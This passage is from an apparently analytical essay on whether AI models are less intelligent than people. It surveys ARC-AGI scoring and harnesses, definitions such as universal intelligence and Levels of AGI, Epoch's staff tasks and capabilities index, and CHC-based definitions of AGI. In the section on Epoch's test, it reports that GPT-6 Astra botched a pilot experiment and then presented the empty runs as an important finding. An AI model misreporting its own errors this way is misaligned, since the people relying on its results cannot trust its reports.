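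*momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, objects that this scoring guarantees people a high mark and comes close to testing only whether a machine matches the best human. The post is right about the high mark, because the human 100% follows from the choice of games and baseline. But it goes too far about the best human, since a model earns partial credit and now needs to match only the median successful player. Still, because of the cap, the test can hardly measure how far a machine exceeds people.

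Some of the people tested could probably have done better, because the sessions rewarded them for leaving hard games quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes, although players could take 20 or more. But the public games are easier than the semi-private ones that models play. On present evidence, the best models beat the average person on every version, including version 3 with the standard harness, but only match the two strong solvers on version 1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

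### Whether the puzzles measure fluid intelligence

Vahdati and colleagues call ARC-AGI a measure of fluid intelligence on which people and machines can compete on equal terms. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* accepts that the puzzles could measure fluid intelligence, because they resemble nonverbal tests such as Raven's matrices, though resemblance is weak evidence of this.

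To make a stronger case that the ARC-AGI puzzles measure fluid intelligence (Gf), researchers would need to give people both the puzzles and established reasoning tests. If the puzzles measure Gf, people's scores on them should correlate with their scores on verbal and numerical reasoning tests as well as on matrices. A correlation with matrices alone might only reflect skill with visual patterns.

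Even strong correlations of this kind would be little evidence about machines, because they would come from comparing people with one another. People see the puzzles as coloured shapes, and most have never practised on them. A model may read the shapes as digits and may have practised on thousands of puzzles, so its score might depend on something other than Gf.

There is some reason to think that a solver can handle a good share of the puzzles with a narrow skill. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for version 2. The network is more than a thousand times smaller than many language models, and nobody would expect it to reason well about anything else. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) adds that accuracy alone does not separate finding the rule from applying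 it or from memory. Mitchell's group found the same difficulty when models gave right answers based on unintended rules.

### Signs that models know the format

The best-known evidence that models are already familiar with ARC-AGI comes from ARC Prize. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2, the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. It must have learned this from ARC-AGI material in training.

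Large-scale practice is a greater concern than knowledge of the colour code, which does not reveal any answers. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that this could produce millions of puzzles and leave few kinds of rule that the model had not trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. A high score would then depend more on practice and less on learning on the spot, whereas most human testers had no practice.

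For version 3 the foundation therefore made the private games unlike the public ones. Developers can still train on games of the same general type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and compares its large gain on version 3 with its much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

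Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on this type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games even though it scored far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, although by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Training on similar games may explain part of the rise in scores, but probably not all of it.

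### How much of a score belongs to the harness

OpenAI raised this objection in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

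In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, but that harnesses containing knowledge of the test are not fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

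Custom harnesses are excluded because they can contain a person's solution. In one version of the public game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while working on three other public games. In another game, BP35, it scored zero with and without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that helped in some games but not in others.

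Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan. The method is general, but people chose it rather than the models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, which suggests that models already had much of the necessary ability before GPT-6 and similar models arrived. By September, GPT-6 Astra was turning games into compact sets of logical rules without a harness of this kind.

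The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because a person remembers from one move to the next what he or she was thinking. A model in the standard harness has to rely on notes, as Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting memories, would have. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Its lower score in the standard harness was therefore mostly due to losing its earlier reasoning between moves, not to an inability to work out the games. The standard score is still useful because it shows how well a model chooses what to write down.

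### Cost per task

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run beside the score because it holds that a system which succeeds only at enormous expense does not reason as people do. This objection is now much weaker for version 2. In December 2025, ARC Prize recorded a score of 54% at $30 per puzzle for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about the human average, at $1.90 per puzzle. The human testers received $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee for attending.

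Games are more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. A human tester tried about nine games in a session, at a cost of less than $20 a game. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity used by a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure reflects the brain's energy efficiency, but it isn't directly comparable with the $340, which is the price charged for using the model, not the cost of running it.

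However, Astra did not reach its score through endless trial and error. In the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum reasoning, at a cost of only $26,098. Thinking more before each move reduced the number of moves so much that the whole run cost less. Price is also a poor measure of efficiency in Chollet's sense, which excludes the cost of computation.

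### Whether the standard keeps moving

ARC Prize has introduced a harder version of the test each time machines have come close to passing the previous one. Faisal reports that a fourth version is due in early 2027. A critic can reasonably ask whether any score would ever be enough.

The foundation replies that the series is meant to change. Its purpose is to find what people can still learn more efficiently than machines, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap a moving target by definition. Chollet had also claimed little for version 1, which he described in January 2025 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence (quoted in Willison, 2025). A system that failed it was almost totally unable to deal with unfamiliar situations, while one that passed had "non-zero fluid intelligence", which said little about how close it was to a person.

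ARC Prize took a similar position when Astra passed version 3. It called the result a major milestone and accepted that Astra could work out unfamiliar environments and achieve goals without specific instructions. But it declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the world. It had already said when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence to call Astra AGI was still lacking.

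This is a consistent position on AGI. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a machine that fails even one fair test that people pass is not AGI, and passing any single test doesn't prove that it is. But failing a harder test doesn't undo what a machine showed by passing an earlier one. The foundation presented versions 1 and 2 as tests of fluid intelligence, and Chollet accepts that machines which passed version 1 have some. Anyone who now denies this can't just point to a harder test, but has to argue that practice or shortcuts produced the scores.

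The planned fourth version will test invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Most people seldom produce an idea that is new to everyone. If the test requires such ideas, a low machine score will not show that machines are below the average person unless ARC Prize also reports the average score of ordinary people.

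## Intelligence as success across many tasks

Chollet's definition penalises a system for the knowledge it starts with. Other definitions count only how widely a system succeeds, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. They give a pretrained model full credit for everything it learned from text, so they may rank machines higher than Chollet's does, depending on which tasks they include and how much weight each task gets.

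### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest definition of this kind in 2007. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The formula is

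intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

The weights have to shrink because there are infinitely many environments, and the sum would otherwise have no limit. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of trying simple explanations first. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10, and two agents that each master one of them:

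| | Simple environment (weight 1/8) | Complex environment (weight 1/1024) | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

A scores 128 times as high as B. It would need less than 1% of the reward available in the simple environment to match B's score.

This seems wrong if the complex environment is a hospital and the simple one is a light that flashes every third second. One defence is that an agent which can run a hospital but cannot predict a flashing light has a very specialised skill. Many complex environments can also add up to the weight of a simple one, so an agent that mastered 128 environments of complexity 10 would equal A. And simple environments can be hard to master, as with Go, whose rules fit into a short program.

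A more basic objection is that nobody can calculate the measure, because, like Chollet's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. The usual reply is that a definition can be correct even if it is impractical, and that researchers can approximate it. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness used short random programs as environments and ranked several learning algorithms plausibly. The same year, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a related test to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and found no clear difference between them. Since nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, either the approximation was poor or simple environments are a poor guide to what people mean by intelligence.

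The measure also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. Another language might have a built-in instruction for the complex environment, so that describing that environment takes only 2 bits, while describing the simple one takes 9. The weights would then be 1/4 and 1/512, and B would score 128 times as high as A.

Defenders reply that any two such languages agree on complexity to within a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This helps little, because a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. A better reply is to require a very small language with no special-purpose instructions. That would rule out the contrived language in the example, but nobody has shown that all small languages rank agents in the same order. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice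 of language can bring an agent's score close to the maximum or minimum possible.

### Definitions by useful work

Companies that build AI usually define their goal by tasks people already care about. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights tasks by their economic value, so a system that proved great theorems but could do no ordinary job would not qualify.

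In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. It has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
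| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system needs to reach a level on only one kind of task, while a general one must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only emerging. Unlike the charter, the scheme excludes physical labour and does not require a system to work on its own.

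"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so the scheme compares a model's English prose with that of fluent, literate speakers. This makes both definitions very demanding. No individual outperforms other people at most valuable work or matches the median specialist in most fields. An accountant, for example, usually cannot do surgery or design a bridge. A machine could therefore fail to meet either definition and still be able to do more than any one person.

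Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a narrower standard of being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This standard excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets it but still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

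The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the output against the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

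In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An average of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because a mistake in one part can spoil the rest. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A person would have had to notice the mistake and run the experiment again.

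The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for a group tracking what is left to automate, but it also makes models more likely to fail every remaining task.

The test supports the conclusion that in November 2026 no model tested could do these tasks to Epoch's standard without supervision. It does not show that models are less intelligent than the average person, who did not take it and would probably fail most of it. A handful of tasks from one research group also cannot represent most economically valuable work.

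The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, supports the same conclusion. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best system scored 2.5% when the test first appeared. Stronger models have come out since, but 15.8% is far below "most", even though every project can be done on a computer.

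The models rank differently on other sets of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They excluded industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, although it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's.

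### Whether "less intelligent than" needs a single scale

If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher whatever weight each task has. When each system is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on the weights. This is true of a comparison between people and the models of 2026, since the models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove but produce charts that a designer would reject.

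Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of intelligence can settle such cases. Their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be good with some and bad with others.
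3. There is no uniquely correct way to divide them into kinds or to weight them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.
4. Strong correlations between abilities would make this matter less, but across species and kinds of system the correlations are weak.
5. Any single scale is therefore arbitrary and discards a great deal of information.

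"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" concludes that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. One absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people lack it. A high IQ score does not show that a system has broad abilities either.

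Universal intelligence is the most ambitious attempt to avoid the third step. It weights tasks by their simplicity instead of by human interests, but the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

The fourth step is weaker when language models are compared with each other, because their benchmark scores correlate strongly enough to produce a general factor. A single number therefore loses less information about how the models differ. But those correlations do not extend to comparisons with people. A model that is better than most people at mathematics may still be worse than most of them at finding errors in a chart.

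The third step also fails to show that every ranking is arbitrary. If every plausible set of weights ranks one system above another, that ranking is not arbitrary, even though the exact scores are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument therefore leaves room for claims that machines are less intelligent than people, but anyone who makes one must show that the ranking holds under a wide range of reasonable weights or say which tasks the claim is about.

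### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers and forecasters still want a single number, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides one by combining many benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so a plain average would favour those that took easy ones. The index instead predicts each score from the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

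The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the units. On the current scale, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The models' ranking depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 when only software benchmarks were included. A high rank on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's staff tasks.

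### Order without distance

Critics of such indices accept that a higher index score usually means a more capable model, but deny that equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. The intervals come from the S-shaped function σ, under which a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped functions can fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the benchmark scores determine only the order of the models.

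A model's estimated capability can depend heavily on how the analyst treats perfect scores. In the equation, no finite capability produces a score of exactly 100%, so the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower one. If α is 1, substituting 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Epoch adopted a new statistical method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the results depend on the score substituted for 100%.

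Benchmarks also change with the models. Designers want tests that separate the best current systems, so scores on newer benchmarks may rise more sharply with small improvements. An apparent acceleration in AI could then come partly from the change in tests. The equation can allow for this, but only by assuming that all benchmarks share the same basic curve.

Even a perfect scale of success on benchmarks need not be a scale of intelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls below half. Its figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If these minutes measured capability directly, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm of the minutes removes this odd result and keeps the models in the same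 order, but the data don't determine whether the minutes or their logarithm is the true scale.

The claim that machines rank below people requires only an order, so the lack of true distances between scores does not refute it. That lack is a more serious problem for claims that machines are far below people, halfway to human level or improving exponentially. The index doesn't support even the claim about rank, because it scores models but not people.

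### General ability scales

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to evaluate AI without relying on a single number or a population of models. They rate the demands of each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Demands run from 0 (none) to 5 or more, and written descriptions and examples define each level.

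GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. Adding or removing other models does not change this score, which they present as an advantage over factor analysis.

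A hypothetical example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint shows why a profile of abilities can be more useful than an average. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 attempts a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, but it will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

The profiles also explain results that look contradictory. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems, 59.1% on graduate science questions and 13.3% on hard olympiad problems, although their creators presented all three sets as tests of reasoning. The olympiad problems required much more reasoning than the school problems, and the science questions also required specialist knowledge. Each of the 20 benchmarks failed to measure something it was meant to measure, measured something it was not meant to, or both.

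Models with more parameters had higher abilities mainly on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models improved on the scales for quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. This resembles the distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence, but the researchers chose separate scales for knowledge and reasoning in advance, so they did not discover that division in the scores.

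The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. The researchers trained a program to make this prediction from each question's demands. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time. The figure was 75% for benchmarks it had not seen, and guessing would give 50%. Predictions based on other ways of classifying the questions were less accurate. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel by showing that some ways of dividing up abilities are better than others, but it does not show how to weight the 18 abilities when combining them into one.

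Zhou and colleagues also claim that their scales have a true zero and meaningful distances, so that a level of 4 would be twice a level of 2. The predictions are weak evidence for this, because their main prediction program, a random forest, checks whether a demand is above or below some threshold. Stretching the gaps between levels without changing their order would leave its predictions almost the same. The agreement between raters shows that people can apply the descriptions consistently, but it does not establish equal spacing either.

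The 15 models are now old, the test has few questions at the highest level, and the study gave no ability profiles for people. Researchers could add profiles for people, since each profile doesn't depend on the others. This would show whether people or models are ahead on each scale.

### What each definition implies about the models of late 2026

*Levels of AGI* gives the least settled result. The best models do much better than an unskilled person on most written tasks, and they often match or beat skilled adults in mathematics and coding. The freelance projects suggest that they still fall short in much visual and design work, so their level depends on how much of that work is on the list of tasks.

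| Definition | Verdict | What could reverse or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None, because nobody can calculate the scores | A choice of reference machine, which could favour either side |
| OpenAI's charter | Models fall short | Counting only kinds of work that models already do well |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least emerging, and competent or better on some tasks | More weight on mathematics and code would raise the level, and more on design would lower it |
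| Epoch's staff tasks | Models rank below Epoch's employees | Comparing models with the general public, or keeping tasks that models have solved |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None, because people have no score | Testing people on the same benchmarks, where a focus on specialist knowledge would favour models |
| General ability scales | A profile with no overall rank | Weights for the 18 scales, once people have profiles too |

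## Human abilities as the standard for general intelligence

Any score that combines many abilities depends on which abilities are on the list. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers adapted psychologists' list of human abilities, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, for machines. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The standard is one educated person, so a machine does not have to match specialists in every occupation.

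### Ten abilities with equal weights

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can judge whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time.

"A Definition of AGI" calls its counterpart of fluid intelligence (Gf) "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve new problems that learned habits and routines alone cannot solve. Induction, which includes matrix puzzles, is worth 4 of its 10 points. Deduction is worth 2, and so is theory of mind, which means working out what other people know or believe, such as whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps knows about the mould. Planning is worth 1 point, and the last point is for a card-sorting game in which the player infers the rule from being told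 "right" or "wrong".

This is broader than Gf because only 6 of the 10 points are for induction and deduction. It is also narrower because it leaves out quantitative reasoning, which psychologists also count as Gf but which here comes under mathematics, mixed with school knowledge.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
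| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, card sorting |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images, combining the two |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, searching a scene, some perception and image-making |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, some voice quality |
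| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 16 were for visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sounds. Poor vision may also have lowered its reasoning score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott (2025) point out that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on matrix puzzles described in words than on the same puzzles shown as pictures, and beat most people on the worded version. Models also did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the puzzles were enlarged without changing their logic. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, the score for on-the-spot reasoning understates how well GPT-5 reasoned, and the same weakness lowers the total several times.

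Hendrycks and colleagues published no human results, so it is also unclear what a real person would score. They explain that 100 represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a degree. Their sample questions include one on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would get these wrong, so the gap between GPT-5 and a typical graduate was probably smaller than 43 points.

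The models of late 2026 have no official score. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja had estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He wrote in a later note on the essay that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

A new score would depend heavily on what counts as memory. One of the storage tasks is to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation, which an agent that saves notes can do. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness, such as relying on a very long input in place of lasting memory. Counting saved notes as memory rather than as a contortion could raise a model's total by up to 10 points.

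### What one zero does to the total

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, sharply limits this. Two abilities at 90% and 10% have an average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, the square root of 90 × 10. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for long-term memory storage.

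Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. The coherence score is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati calculates coherence scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%.

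Fourati penalises imbalance because abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst parts, and warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it could not store memories. They therefore recommend publishing the ability profile along with the total score.

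A person with one severe weakness can still have strong abilities. A mathematician born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put this person's general intelligence at zero. Henry Molaison scored above average on intelligence tests despite his amnesia. Fourati cites the positive correlations between people's abilities as evidence that abilities depend on one another, but these correlations do not show that losing one ability disables the rest.

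The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 1%, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 57.1%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 39%. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 only because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which does not measure GPT-5's abilities. For the profile that averages 57%, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15%, and replacing it with a billionth gives 8%.

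The score also depends on how finely a researcher divides the abilities. When Fourati applies geometric means within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, because it failed the card-sorting game, which is worth one point in a hundred.

Fourati's evidence for the coherence score is that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 10% or 18% depending on the version. This looks like a coincidence, because the best models now get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2, while a model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would have a coherence score of only about 36%.

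### DeepMind's faculties and human sample

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

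Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as estimating how likely its answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning and suppressing a habitual response. Social cognition includes negotiation and persuasion. CHC theory covers parts of these three abilities but doesn't establish any of them as a broad ability. Processing speed is a broad ability in CHC theory, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network.

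Fluid reasoning has a smaller role in this framework than in CHC theory. It is one of five kinds of problem solving, alongside mathematics, algorithms, common sense and scientific discovery. A model could therefore do well on problem solving overall while reasoning poorly about unfamiliar patterns.

Burnell and colleagues define their comparison group more precisely than "a well-educated adult". They want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks as the machines, with the same instructions and tools. The profile would show the percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

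They describe a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses. If scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, roughly as people's scores on mental tests do, only about one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. A below-median score on one faculty would therefore not by itself show that a machine was less intelligent than the average person.

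The framework has not yet been used to rank any machine. Its published profiles are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Whether people are general

Some researchers reject the human standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised, so matching it cannot make a machine general.

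Goldfeder and colleagues start from evolution, which made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. People seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the tasks they cannot do, and training does not remove these limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary chess programs play far better, so Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good at chess only by human standards.

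Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied in December 2025 that this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is success in every possible environment. He said a brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

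Both sides use the wrong standard. One considers what people could do with unlimited time and memory, but under those conditions a basic laptop can also compute anything computable, so this standard does little to distinguish people from simple machines. The other counts every possible problem. For example, a rule that answers yes or no to each combination of ten yes-or-no facts must cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Nearly all of them have no pattern and can only be memorised as a list, so failing to learn them quickly is not a sign of narrow intelligence.

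Chess is a better example because it has plenty of structure. But Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people play, not on how many kinds of things they can learn. People can be general in this sense without being the best at anything. A person who learns chess, cooking and contract law to a modest standard has more range than a program that plays only chess, however well it plays.

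In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a different objection, that neither people nor machines have general intelligence, because abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are common, no system will be best at everything. A system could still be good at a great many things, which is all most definitions of AGI require.

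### Speed of adaptation

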